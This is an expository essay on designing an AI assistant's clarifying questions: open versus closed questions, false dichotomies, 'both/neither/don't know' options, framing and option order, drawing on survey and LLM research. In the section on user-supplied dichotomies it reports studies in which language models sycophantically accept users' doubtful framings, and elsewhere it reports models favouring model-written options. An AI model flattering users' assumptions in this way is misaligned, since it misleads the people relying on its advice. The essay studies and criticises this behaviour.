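Schuman and Scott deliberately used a bad list, but a sensible one can have a similar effect. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll taken after the 2008 presidential election, which asked voters what one issue had mattered most to them. In the closed version, interviewers read out five issues, and people could again name something else. The economy was the most common answer in both versions, but 58% chose it from the list while only 35% volunteered it. Answers outside the list changed more, from 43% of replies to the open question to 8% of replies to the closed one.

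In both surveys, then, letting people give another answer did little to bring out the answers missing from the list. In a review of research on survey questions, Schaeffer and Presser point out that people bring the norms of ordinary conversation into an interview, which may be one reason. If a friend asks, "Is it the money or the job itself?", you would naturally assume the friend wants to talk about one of those. People may assume the same when an assistant lists options.

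A list can also remind people of something they care about but had forgotten. In another experiment, Schuman and Scott asked about the most important events of the past half-century. Few people volunteered the invention of the computer, probably because the word "event" made them think of wars and assassinations, but far more chose it from a list. An open question therefore also frames what people think about. Someone asked "What is on your mind about the offer?" may not mention their friends in the city, because friends don't seem like part of a job offer.

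It can also be hard to tell whether a list has reminded people of a real concern or just given them an answer. According to KFF's *What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?*, 58% of Republican likely voters rated the deficit "extremely important" when it appeared on a list, making it their second most important issue. Only 12% named it when asked openly for their top issue. Both figures can be accurate, because a person can find several issues extremely important but name only one. An assistant would misread such answers if it assumed that every item a user ticked was on their mind.

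Open questions take more effort to answer, especially on a phone, and critics have long suspected that they measure how articulate people are. Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, tested this suspicion using American election surveys. Nearly everyone answered the open questions, and the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the particular topic rather than unable to respond. This suggests that most people can answer open questions, though saying what you think of a political party is easier than explaining why a job offer worries you.

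An assistant can ask an open question and then offer an interpretation of the answer for the person to confirm, but people may confirm interpretations that don't fit. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo et al., 2025) describes a survey of 1,800 Americans that used this approach. After an open answer, a chatbot assigned it to a category and asked whether the category was right. People nearly always said yes. When asked the reasons for their view of the economy, they confirmed 96% of the chatbot's categories, while independent coders agreed with only 67%. People chose "None of the above" less than 5% of the time, but the coders thought it was correct for 10% to 40% of answers, depending on the question.

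An assistant that listens to a long, tangled account and replies, "It sounds as if this is really about your career. Is that right?" is suggesting an answer again, which it had avoided by asking an open question. The person may agree out of politeness, or because the summary is close enough. Barari and colleagues had better results when the chatbot asked people to say more, as the answers became more specific and contained more explanation. The survey took about six minutes instead of three and slightly more people dropped out at the first question, but those who finished were only a little less satisfied.

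### Scoring a question by the information it yields

Some systems calculate which question to ask. They consider what a person might prefer, estimate how likely each possibility is, and choose the question that should reduce the uncertainty most. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, set out the standard method. It measures uncertainty by entropy, written H and counted in bits:

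H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possibility. When all the possibilities are equally likely, this is simply the base-2 logarithm of their number, so four possibilities give 2 bits and a single certain one gives 0. The expected information gain (EIG) of a question q is the uncertainty before asking, minus the average uncertainty after the answer:

EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ p(y | q) × H(θ | y, q)

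Here, θ is the person's preference and y is an answer. The sum weights each possible answer by its probability.

Suppose the assistant assumes that the main concern of the person with the job offer is equally likely to be the salary, the new work, the partner's job or the partner's parent. Four equally likely possibilities amount to 2 bits of uncertainty. The assistant asks, "Is this more about what you would gain, or about your partner's life here?" Either answer leaves two possibilities, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the question provides 2 − 1 = 1 bit of information.

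"Is this about the salary or something else?" separates one of the four possibilities from the other three. There is a one-in-four chance that the person says "the salary", which leaves no uncertainty, and a three-in-four chance that three possibilities remain, which leaves 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the question removes about 0.81 of the original 2 bits. A system that uses this score would instead ask about gains and the partner.

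Lopsided questions score lower by this calculation. If one person in twenty is worried about their pension, "Is this about your pension or about something else?" yields only 0.29 bits. But as long as people answer reliably, the score of a two-answer question depends only on how evenly it divides the possibilities, so the method favors even splits whether or not they make sense to anyone. For example, a question that grouped the salary with the partner's parent, and the new work with the partner's job, would also yield exactly 1 bit.

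The more serious limitation is that the calculation can leave out the right possibility. Suppose the person is troubled by a promise they once made to their partner never to move again. The question about gains and the partner still scores 1 bit, because the formula uses only the four listed possibilities and their probabilities. The person picks the closer option, "your partner's life here". The assistant then asks whether it is the partner's job or the partner's parent, which scores another bit, and the person settles for one of them. Both questions got the highest possible score and the calculated uncertainty is now zero, but the conclusion is false.

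A fifth possibility, "something else", would let the system recognize that none of the other four fitted, but it would still need to ask an open question to find out about the promise.

Existing systems share this limitation. Handa and colleagues built a system to recommend news articles. Before the user had said anything, GPT-4 wrote a list of ten features, such as whether an article discusses science. For each question, the user then chose between two combinations of those features. In a test with around 40 people per version, the system predicted which articles people would prefer more accurately than a language model that chose its own comparisons. The system by Bose and colleagues also chooses from a fixed list, which has 15 criteria, and they acknowledge that it doesn't help people form preferences they haven't yet considered.

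Two other results from the news experiment favor open questions. A language model predicting people's choices from the conversation alone did far better after open questions than after comparisons, although the full system did better still. People who had answered the language model's comparisons thought at first that these had covered their preferences well, but they rated the coverage much lower after seeing real articles. Someone weighing a job offer might not discover such gaps until after they had moved.

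Open questions from a model still reflected its assumptions. One user complained that the chatbot ignored much of what they wrote, "as though it had its own 'agenda'".

### When there is no preference to report

The best objection to open questions may be that some people don't have an answer to give. If they haven't yet formed a preference, a list of options at least gives them something to react to.

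Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that assistants should help people construct preferences as well as ask about them. They borrow a distinction from economics between three kinds of product features. People already know what they want from the first kind, such as price, so a question is enough. With the second, they need to see examples before they can tell what they like. With the third, they don't know enough to judge and need an explanation. For example, someone who has never heard of lug depth, which affects where hiking boots are safe, can't say how deep the lugs should be.

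The same features can fall into different groups for different people. Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater and let them request examples or an explanation instead of answering. Everyone made such a request at least once. Of those who saw examples, 85% then stated a preference, as did 75% of those who read an explanation.

These figures show that help gets people to answer, but not that the answers are good. The researchers counted any preference that people wrote down, without checking whether people still held it later or whether different examples would have led to a different one. They also did not compare these people with others who only got more time. In Schuman and Scott's survey, a list of problems changed the answers a lot, so some of the new preferences here may have come from the examples.

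The researchers also built a benchmark in which AI models advise simulated shoppers who begin with only some of their preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start. After five turns of conversation with the model, shoppers ended up with the right item only 28% of the time. None of the five models exceeded 56% for any type of product. Newer models may do better, but the task is also easier in one respect than helping with a life decision. Each simulated shopper has a target item, so a correct preference exists from the start and the model only has to bring it out. Someone undecided about a move may have no such target.

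The objection therefore applies to closed questions as well. A person who can't say how deep the lugs should be can't choose sensibly between "shallow" and "deep" either, but they can still click one, and the click looks like a preference. If asked an open question, they would probably have said "I don't know", and the assistant could have seen that it needed to explain something.

In the job example, the person can probably say what salary they need. They may not know how they would feel about seeing their partner only on weekends until they have imagined an ordinary week, including the Friday train, the Sunday goodbye, and who takes the partner's father to the hospital on Tuesday. The assistant should help them picture that week before asking them to choose. Similarly, if the offer includes company shares that they would lose by leaving within two years, the assistant should explain how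 that works before asking whether they prefer shares or cash. It should also vary its examples, describing a good week as well as a bad one, because a single example can steer a person as easily as a list of options can.

### Asking openly first and listing afterward

The evidence supports asking an open question first when the answer could be something the designer hasn't thought of and a badly chosen frame would matter. The assistant should offer a list only after the person has named some considerations of their own, and it should build the list from those.

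Pew Research Center warns that when related closed questions come first, people are much more likely to repeat ideas from them in their open answers. An assistant that starts with "career or relationship?" can't then get an uninfluenced answer by asking "What else is on your mind?" Pew also says researchers sometimes pilot an open question and use the common answers to write the closed version. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), on Schuman and Stanley Presser's book about survey experiments, gives similar advice to start with open questions and test a lot. In a conversation, an assistant can pilot the open question with the same person who will be offered the options.

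People also seem to want more concrete choices as a conversation goes on. In *When and How to Ask*, Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026) showed 328 people conversations at different stages and asked which reply they would prefer. Early on, most favored broad questions, such as what kinds of films they enjoy. Once the preferences in the conversation were more specific, most favored a choice between particular items. The study didn't test whether the questions people preferred helped them, and its results may not apply to decisions harder than choosing a film, such as choosing a city. Nobody seems to have tested whether it is better to start with broad questions or specific options in conversations about personal decisions.

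With the job offer, the assistant might begin with "What has been on your mind since the offer came?" If the person mentions the salary and their partner's father, it can ask them to say more about each. It would offer a list only after that: "You've mentioned the salary and your partner's father. Some people in this position also think about friends they would leave, or ask whether they could work remotely. Does either of those matter to you?" The list can still remind the person of things they hadn't mentioned, and it's clear which considerations came from them and which from the assistant. If the person can't answer the opening question, an example or an explanation is a better next step than a choice between two opposites.

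For some questions, the assistant can safely start with a list of options. "Have you already signed the contract?" has two answers, and the assistant can be sure it knows both. A closed question, such as whether a draft email to the employer should be formal or friendly, is also fine when a poor choice would be obvious and easy to undo. When a reasonable guess would serve most people, the assistant can write the email without asking.

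## Drawing up the options

Once someone has named a few concerns of their own, an assistant can offer a list. To draw one up, the assistant collects possible answers, checks whether they overlap or leave anything out, and adds answers such as "both" or "don't know" where a person could truthfully give them. A designer who writes "career or relationship?" has skipped these steps. The assistant then cuts the list to a length people will read.

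### From candidates to a list

The first answers that come to mind tend to share one viewpoint. The person with the job offer will probably think of the salary and the new work. Their partner would bring up a job of their own and a father who needs care. The employer would care about the start date and the number of days in the office. A friend in the old city would ask how often they would still see each other. The same person two years from now might ask how hard it would be to move back. An assistant can consider all these viewpoints before it writes any options, and the user only has to read the result.

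The candidate options will mix concerns, such as the father's health, with courses of action, such as working remotely. These belong in separate questions, because someone can worry about the father and also want to work remotely, and a mixed list would make them choose between the two. Concerns can overlap as long as the person may choose several. No list of concerns is ever complete, so the question has to let the person add others.

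Courses of action are easier to cover. One way is to start with a true dichotomy and keep dividing the branches. For example, a person takes a job or doesn't. If they take it, they can live in the new city, stay where they are and work remotely, or split the week between the two. If they live in the new city, their partner comes along or doesn't. That makes five mutually exclusive courses of action. Each division is still worth checking for gaps. This one leaves out the possibility that the couple lives in a town between the two cities.

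*Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) gives a rule for repairing arguments that rest on a false dichotomy, and the rule is also useful for cutting the list of options. A good repair either names a real third option or shows that the two sides are the only ones in this case, for example by explaining what closed off the options in between. Likewise, an assistant may drop an option if it can say what rules it out. It can drop remote work if the employer has refused it, and the town in between if the cities are a flight apart. "My partner doesn't want to move" is not enough to drop moving together, because the partner may not have refused.

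An assistant can also merge options if the difference between them doesn't matter yet. Moving alone and dividing the week both mean living apart some of the time. That leaves four options: move together, live apart some of the time, stay and work remotely, or turn the job down.

### "Both", "neither", "in between" and "don't know"

Which extra answers a two-sided question needs depends on how its sides are related. "Does the contract allow remote work?" has two contradictory answers, so "both" and "neither" would make no sense. A question needs a "neither" if its sides can both be false (contraries) and a "both" if they can both be true (subcontraries). The career-or-relationship question needs "both" and "neither". A middle answer makes sense only if the sides are ends of a scale, as with moving soon or moving late. "Don't know" can apply however the sides are related, because people can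 be unsure even about a true dichotomy, as when someone hasn't read the contract and doesn't know whether it allows remote work.

For "Is this about your career or your relationship?", the four answers would mean quite different things:

| Answer | What the person would be reporting |
|---|---|
| Both | Each matters a great deal, which is why the decision is hard |
| In between | The two weigh about equally, whether that is a lot or a little |
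| Neither | The worry is about something else, such as leaving friends |
| Don't know | The person hasn't worked out what is bothering them |

People often choose a middle answer when a question offers one but rarely volunteer it. *Effect of Branching Middle Responses in Dichotomous Polar Scales in Web Surveys* (Suzer Gurtekin, 2022) reports that in telephone surveys, between 11% and 49% of respondents choose a middle position they would not have mentioned unprompted. An assistant that offers two opposite answers and waits for the user to object will therefore miss many people who are in between.

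Studies disagree on whether offering a middle option changes the balance between the two sides. *Middle alternatives revisited* (Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, 2014) reviews experiments that gave some people a middle option and others none, on questions such as whether marijuana laws should become stricter, become less strict or stay the same. Schuman and Presser found that the middle option drew about equally from both sides. Two other teams found that it did change the balance, but only slightly and in no consistent direction.

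These experiments can't show which version of a question is better. Kalton and Schuman (1982) point out in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* that researchers can check a reported wage against a payslip but have nothing similar for an opinion. If 30% of people choose the middle option when a question offers one, they may really hold a middle view, or they may have chosen it to avoid taking a side.

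Some middle answers are also ambiguous. "Keep the law as it is" states a position, but someone with a moderate view and someone with no view could both choose "neither agree nor disagree". Sturgis and colleagues asked each of 3,113 people in Britain about one of three obscure topics: the performance of the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. The printed answer card had a "neither" option but no "don't know", although interviewers accepted "don't know" as an answer. Only 41% to 58% of people took a side, depending on the topic. Interviewers then asked everyone who chose "neither" whether they had an opinion "right in the middle" or didn't really have one. Sturgis and colleagues concluded that people use "neither" to say "I don't know".

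They explain this by people's reluctance to admit ignorance, which they expected to be most common among those who are interested in the subject and feel they should have an opinion. Someone who has thought about a job offer for two weeks could well feel the same.

"Partly" has a different meaning. *Mismatching middle options* (Höhne and Krebs, 2020) treats it as a sign of ambivalence, meaning that a person has both positive and negative feelings. *Scale mid points* (Martinsson, 2019) lists indecision, indifference, lack of interest and lack of knowledge among the reasons that earlier research has found for choosing the midpoint. Because people choose the middle for so many reasons, an assistant can learn very little from a single middle button. Adding a vague middle option can also make answers less reliable. In work that Sturgis and colleagues cite, three-point scales were less reliable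 than two-point ones.

Survey researchers object, with good reason, that tired or bored people use these extra answers to avoid thinking. This is less of a concern for a reflection agent, because its users came to think, and "I don't know yet" is useful information about where they are in their thinking. Pressing people to pick a side may not help anyway. Sturgis and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which asking people who had chosen the middle option which way they leaned did not make the measurements more valid.

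### What people choose when a dilemma has four options

Someone has to invent a compromise, so it is more than a middle answer. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people and models can choose invented options as well as the original two. Its MoralAltDataset contains 307 two-sided moral dilemmas: 156 conflicts between people, drawn from film plots, and 151 situations an AI system might face at work, for example in health care or education.

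Each dilemma has two added options. The first is a compromise, which keeps at least one moral aim from each side and includes a definite rule for trading them off. The second is a reframed option, which changes what the conflict is about. It may bring in a new principle, a person the dilemma left out, or a different time span or institution. With the job offer, a compromise might be to take the job for six months, come home every weekend and return for good if the father's health gets worse. A reframed option might be to ask the employer to base the job in the person's own city.

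Five people judged each dilemma with all four options in random order, and the option with the most votes counted as the group's choice. One of the two added options won in about 60% of dilemmas, so a question with only the original two would have left out the group's choice in those cases. Compromises won in 35% to 38% of dilemmas and reframed options in about 25%. Random picks would have chosen an added option half the time, so people's preference for them was modest.

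The sample was small, with 31 people aged 19 to 34 across this experiment and a two-option version. But Choi and colleagues cite a larger experiment on war dilemmas, in which 71% of 1,745 participants chose an intermediate option at least once. However, the added options rarely won when a dilemma between people concerned safety.

Fifteen models also chose among the four options. Their choices differed sharply depending on who had written the added ones:

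| Who chose | Chose an added option written by people | Chose an added option written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 90% |
| All 15 models, on average | 41% | 82% |

This comparison is only descriptive, because people wrote the added options for 164 dilemmas and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. GPT-5's dilemmas may have been better suited to compromise. People's rate hardly differed between the two sets, which is evidence against that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because models may respond to features of a dilemma that people ignore. Choi and colleagues also had GPT-5 write options for the 164 dilemmas that people had covered, so they could settle the question by having the models choose again on those dilemmas with GPT-5's options in place of the human ones.

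If the gap is real, models favoring their own work can't fully explain it, because models from other companies showed it too, although for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was only 14 percentage points. Models may all tend to favor a certain kind of option, perhaps one that spells out a rule and gives each side something. An assistant that writes four options and then marks one as the best fit could be rewarding that style, which made no visible difference to people. A second model checking the list might not help, because it could have the same tendency. Until someone runs the missing comparison, it is safer to have people judge whether a list is good.

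The wording of the task also affected the models' choices. The instructions were to consider whether an option was ethical, practical and helpful in resolving the conflict, and the last criterion is close to a request for a compromise. With a neutral instruction, all 12 models in a follow-up test chose the added options less often. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 66% to 53%.

Choi and colleagues also used a model to label and compare the values that the winning options represented. In the dilemmas between people, offering four options instead of two reduced the share of choices that represented freedom by 4 to 8 percentage points among the seven models they reported, but by less than one point among people. An assistant with a similar tendency might keep proposing arrangements to someone who just wants to take the job and is entitled to.

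Models are nonetheless good at drafting options. In a separate study, 61 people compared pairs of options for the same dilemma. GPT-5's compromises won 58% of their comparisons, and the human-written ones won 29%. The human writers were graduate students or graduates, and they had at most eight minutes per dilemma because they worked through at least 15 in about two hours. GPT-5's reframed options were rated no more practical than theirs (44% against 43%). The researchers' checklist includes whether the other people involved would realistically cooperate. An assistant should ask that before it suggests dividing the week between two cities, which requires an employer's agreement and enough money for a second rent.

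### An added option also steers

A new option can change how people choose between the old ones even if nobody picks it. Consumer researchers have known of two versions of this since the 1980s. In the decoy effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the originals makes that original more popular. For instance, adding "move to the new city without a job" would make taking the job there look better. In the compromise effect, an option gains support when a more extreme one is added and it becomes the middle choice. A move to another city looks moderate next to "take a job on another continent".

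Moral choices can shift in a similar way. Choi and colleagues cite work by Ezio Di Nucci on the trolley problem, in which people decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. He found that people became much less willing to divert it when they were also given the option to sacrifice themselves.

Adding options can change a model's choices too. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports tests of a decision model called Jev on tasks such as sorting bank customers' requests. Every added option shifted the model's odds between the original two. An unrelated option changed its top choice in 5% to 6% of the banking cases, and a near-copy of an existing option did so in 15%. In contested cases, an unrelated option changed the top choice 14% to 16% of the time, and a near-copy did so 31% of the time. An assistant that ranks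 its own options might therefore rank them differently if it wrote one of them twice.

Both longer and shorter lists of options steer people. A new option can also give people a good reason to compare the original ones differently. For example, a person who learns that the employer allows remote work has reason to reconsider moving. Decoys are objectionable because they change how people compare the options without giving them such a reason.

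A designer can therefore require every option to be one that somebody in this position might actually choose. That excludes decoys, and a check for near-copies removes the additions that distorted Jev's choices most. Neither measure prevents the compromise effect, because a good option can still lie between two others. An assistant can at least state the middle option's drawbacks, such as the second rent and the Sunday trains, so that people don't choose it just because it is in the middle. It can also ask which options the person wants to think through, without asking them to choose one. Both precautions seem sensible, but no experiments appear to have tested them with assistants.

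### Four options and "Other"

Claude can ask users multiple-choice questions through an Anthropic tool that allows one to four questions at a time, each with two to four options. A question that offers "both" and "neither" alongside two opposing answers has no room for "don't know". Claude can free up a place by letting users select several options, which makes "both" unnecessary.

Within these limits, an assistant could replace "Is this about your career or your relationship?" with two questions:

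| Question | Options | Answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| What is on your mind about the offer? | The pay and the work; your partner's job and family; leaving friends and home; I can't tell yet | Several |
| Which of these would you like to think through first? | Moving together; living apart some of the time; staying and working remotely; turning the job down | One |

Someone who wants the job because the salary would let the couple afford a child can now select the first two concerns. The second question is about what to explore, so choosing "moving together" doesn't commit anyone to moving. The list of concerns is still incomplete. For example, it has no place for a promise never to move again.

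Anthropic's guide recommends that applications deal with such gaps by adding an "Other" choice with a text field after Claude's options and passing on whatever the user types. In the guide's sample program, users can even type "i don't know".

An "other" option is worth including, but it makes up for an incomplete list less than it seems to. It did little in Schuman and Scott's survey or in the election poll that Pew Research Center describes. In the election poll, if the people given the list had the same concerns as those asked the open question, about four in five of those with an unlisted concern chose a listed one instead.

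Selecting a listed option takes a tap, while "Other" takes typing and requires people to know what is missing. Choosing "Other" also means accepting the question. If the listed options are "career" and "relationship", a person who chooses "Other" is expected to name a third topic, when they might have wanted to say that the two can't be separated.

Survey researchers can read the "Other" answers and add the common ones to the next version of the questionnaire. Claude writes new options each time, so one user's typed answer won't improve the next user's list unless the developer arranges for that.

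Anthropic's tool also supports a better remedy, in which the application lets users dismiss the questions and type a general reply. Claude then receives that reply in place of the individual answers. A button marked "These aren't the right questions" would make rejecting a frame nearly as easy as accepting it.

### When the person brings the dichotomy

Sometimes the false dichotomy comes from the user, who might write, "I have to choose between my career and my relationship. Which should come first?" The assistant can answer in those terms or question whether the user has to choose.

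Models mostly accept the user's framing. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models for social sycophancy, which they define as protecting a user's self-image too much. For one measure, GPT-4o judged whether each reply challenged the user's assumptions or worked within them. Models left the framing unchallenged in 88% of answers to 3,027 requests for advice, compared with 60% for people. Models also did not challenge doubtful assumptions in 86% of replies to 3,777 statements that contained them, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me".

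The human figure shows that accepting a frame is normal and often right. If someone asks how to word a resignation letter, a friend doesn't usually begin by questioning the decision to resign.

Newer models behave similarly, though how often they do so can depend on how people access them. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested models on 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. ChatGPT-5.3 accepted the writer's framing in about 93% of replies in the consumer app, compared with 63% through the developer interface. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted it in 60% and 45%, respectively. DeepSeek's model showed almost no difference, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash accepted the framing slightly less often in the app.

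These percentages are probably too high. Klem and Peters had two people rate 100 of the replies. Where the two agreed, they found that 30% of replies accepted the framing, while the automated judge's figure was 52%. Cheng and colleagues had found much closer agreement between the judge and their own raters. *FIGS* (2026) varied the style of replies and found that the framing measure also flagged many that had reached the right conclusion. The gap between ChatGPT's app and its developer interface is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the figures don't show how often a model should have objected. They also cover every kind of doubtful assumption, and nobody seems to have counted false dichotomies separately.

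The habit is hard to correct. When Cheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to accept framings less often where appropriate, its acceptance rate on advice questions fell from 34 percentage points above the human rate to 58 points below it, so it challenged nearly everyone. Training a smaller model on replies that handled framing well made little difference. Asking GPT-4o for two opposite perspectives worked better, bringing it to 9 points below the human rate. But this could leave a dichotomy unchallenged, because two opposite perspectives on "career or relationship?" would most likely be a case for the career and a case for the relationship.

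*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) uses a method that seems easier to adapt. Before answering, the model works out what it would say if it ignored the user's assumption. An assistant could draft its list of options as though the person had never mentioned the two poles, then check whether the list includes anything the person left out.

The assistant still has to raise the missing option tactfully. Saying "That's a false dichotomy, and many people have both" corrects someone who asked for help, even if it's true. It also assumes they haven't tried to have both, when they may have spent a month negotiating with the employer. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models ask for missing context, though they warn that doing so every time would make conversations worse. One factual question is often enough: "Has the employer said whether you could do some of the work from where you live now?" If the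 employer has refused, the person can say so briefly, and the assistant can help with the choice they described. If they never asked, they have a new option to look into, and the assistant hasn't told them they were reasoning badly.

The person may also be repeating someone else's dichotomy. If the partner said, "It's the job or me," challenging the dichotomy means challenging the partner. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) makes this distinction in its instructions for judging advice, which count only challenges to the user's own framing. An assistant might ask what the partner said and whether the two of them have talked since. It shouldn't assume that the ultimatum is negotiable, because if the partner means it, the person has only those two options.

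## Wording the options and putting them in order

The list for the job offer now has four options: move together, live apart some of the time, stay and work remotely, or turn the job down. The assistant still has to word them and put one first. It could describe living apart as "see each other every weekend" or as "spend five days a week apart", and both would be accurate. In experiments, changes like this have shifted the share of people choosing an option by 20 percentage points or more.

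### The same facts as gains or losses

In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programs to fight it. One group of 152 read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first program. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first program, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first program, although saving 200 of the 600 people is the same as letting 400 die.

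Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, which assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point. Each further life saved or lost adds a little less than the one before. In a later version of the theory, they estimated that a gain of x feels like x^0.88. Ignoring how people weigh probabilities, the first group's comparison is then:

- 200 saved for certain: 200^0.88 ≈ 106
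- a one-in-three chance of 600 saved: ⅓ × 600^0.88 ≈ 93

The certain gain feels larger, so people take it. For losses, the same curve puts the felt loss at about 195 for 400 certain deaths and 186 for a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths, so the gamble feels less bad. Under the theory, losses also count about twice as much as gains, but this doubles both loss figures and doesn't change which is smaller.

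Later studies found the same pattern with a smaller gap. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports that across more than 40 studies with similar problems, 63% of people chose the certain option when it was worded as a gain and 41% when it was worded as a loss, a gap of 22 points compared with 50 in the original. A more recent project that varied the topic, the numbers and the layout found a gap of about 26 points. *Online panels in social science research* reports gaps of 33 and 27 points in two online samples, and the effect was no weaker among people who had seen the problem before.

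Estimates of the effect size have risen over time. Kühberger's first meta-analysis, in 1998, found a d of 0.31. A 2018 update that corrected for unpublished results found 0.52, and a large replication project that counted every laboratory's result found 0.60. Selective publication is therefore unlikely to explain the effect. If the two groups in such an experiment are alike, a 22-point gap means at least 22 people in 100 would have chosen differently under the other wording.

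A designer can't assume that careful users are immune to framing. Kühberger found no consistent link between people's thinking style and how much framing affects them, and skill with numbers made little difference. Some experiments found a smaller effect when people had to deliberate. In another, the wording changed how people rated the certain option but had little effect on how they rated the gamble. For the job offer, that suggests first checking the description of staying, since the person usually knows the results of that option best.

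Most wording choices in a conversation don't involve a gamble, and the evidence on their effects is more mixed. Describing one quality of a thing positively or negatively, such as calling beef 80% lean or 20% fat, seems to affect what people think of it. But in a meta-analysis of food studies that Kühberger cites, the effect was large for attitudes (d = 0.82) and close to zero for what people intended to do (d = 0.05). Messages that stress the benefits of acting and messages that stress the drawbacks of not acting differ very little in persuasiveness (d of around 0.10). So the choice between "you'd earn $10,000 more by going" and "you'd miss out on $10,000 by staying" may matter less than designers fear.

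The evidence for these effects comes mainly from questionnaires, but similar biases also appear in conversation. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,100 people worked through classic decision scenarios with a chatbot and still showed robust biases.

### Giving both descriptions

The simplest way to avoid a framing effect is to state both halves of the outcome. In an experiment by Druckman that Kühberger describes, the certain option read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and the framing effect disappeared. Kühberger points out that people may have responded to seeing both words or to seeing both numbers. A designer can use the result without knowing which explanation is right, for example by describing an option as "together at weekends and apart on weekdays".

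In emphasis framing, the two sides stress different considerations, and balancing them is harder. The political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) asked people whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally. About 85% were in favor when the question stressed free speech, and 45% when it stressed public safety. In their experiments, people who heard both considerations were more likely to take the side that matched their own values, which is close to the effect a reflection agent should have.

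Competing frames don't always cancel out. In experiments by Chong and Druckman (2007), a strong argument still influenced people more than a weak one when they saw both. So an assistant that mentions one consideration for each side can look balanced and still steer the person. "Your partner's father needs care, though the new office sounds nicer" gives each side one clause but leaves little doubt about the answer. To balance the two, the assistant would have to use the best reason it has heard for each side, and it may need to ask the person for one.

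### What survey writers know about wording

Questions that use apparently opposite words, such as "forbid" and "allow", may not get opposite answers. In 1941, Donald Rugg reported an American poll that asked some people whether the country should "forbid" public speeches against democracy and others whether it should "allow" them. Among those with an opinion, 54% would forbid the speeches, but 75% would not allow them. Schuman and Presser found a broadly similar gap when they repeated the question in the 1970s. The linguist Bregje Holleman later argued that people hold the same opinion under both wordings, but "forbid" sounds so strong that someone with a mild objection to the speeches says no to forbidding them.

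The same thing can happen with a personal decision. Someone who is lukewarm about living apart may answer no to both "Would you rule out living apart?" and "Would you be happy living apart?" An assistant would then keep the option on the list if it asked only the first question, but drop it if it asked only the second. It is safer to ask, "How would you feel about living apart during the week?"

People also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Schuman and Presser asked some Americans whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions, and about 60% did. When others were given the reverse statement, that social conditions are more to blame, about 57% agreed. Pew Research Center found that 55% of people agreed that military strength is the best way to ensure peace. When others had to choose between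 that statement and one in favor of diplomacy, only 33% chose military strength.

Survey writers usually prefer a choice between two statements because people tend to agree with a single statement. When an assistant offers such a choice, though, the two statements may form a false dichotomy. For example, a choice between "I mostly want this job" and "I mostly want to stay near my partner's family" leaves out people who want the two equally, unless the assistant adds a "both" option.

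A leading question suggests its own answer, sometimes through a single word. In 1975, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus reported that people asked how often they had headaches gave an average of 2.2 a week when the question included the word "frequently" and 0.7 when it included "occasionally". In "How badly would you miss your friends?", the word "badly" similarly suggests an answer. A tag such as "don't you think?" goes further by turning the question into a statement and asking for agreement. People may find a tag harder to resist than a single loaded word, or they may notice it and push back, but the headache experiment didn't test tags.

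An assistant can also steer a person by mentioning a consequence of only one option. Before the Iraq war, 68% of Americans in a Pew poll favored military action to remove Saddam Hussein. When the question added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties", support fell to 43%. The casualties were a good reason to hesitate, so the longer question isn't obviously worse. The wording becomes a problem when the assistant mentions the second rent under "live apart" but no drawback under "turn the job down".

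The order of the options also affects which one people choose. According to Pew, people tend to pick items near the top of a list they read themselves and near the end of a list an interviewer reads out. Ohio rotates the order of candidates' names between precincts, which let Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick (1998) measure the effect in real elections. A candidate's position on the ballot made a detectable difference in about half of 118 races, and being first was nearly always an advantage, averaging 2.5 percentage points. Someone with a job offer knows far more about the options than a voter knows about candidates for county office, so order may affect them less.

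Survey researchers offset the effect of order by shuffling the options, unless the options have a natural order, such as one to five days in the office. Across thousands of people, the advantages of position even out. But a person who asks an assistant about a job offer sees only one order, so shuffling just leaves to chance which option gets the better position. Shuffling is still worth doing, because otherwise the model's habits would determine the order, and because it lets a tester swap the options and measure how much their order affects the answers. Asking the person which option they want to think through first helps them more, since coming first then gives an option less of an advantage.

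### How a person's own wording comes back

Assistants often take their wording from the user instead of choosing it themselves, and they adjust what they say to the terms the person uses.

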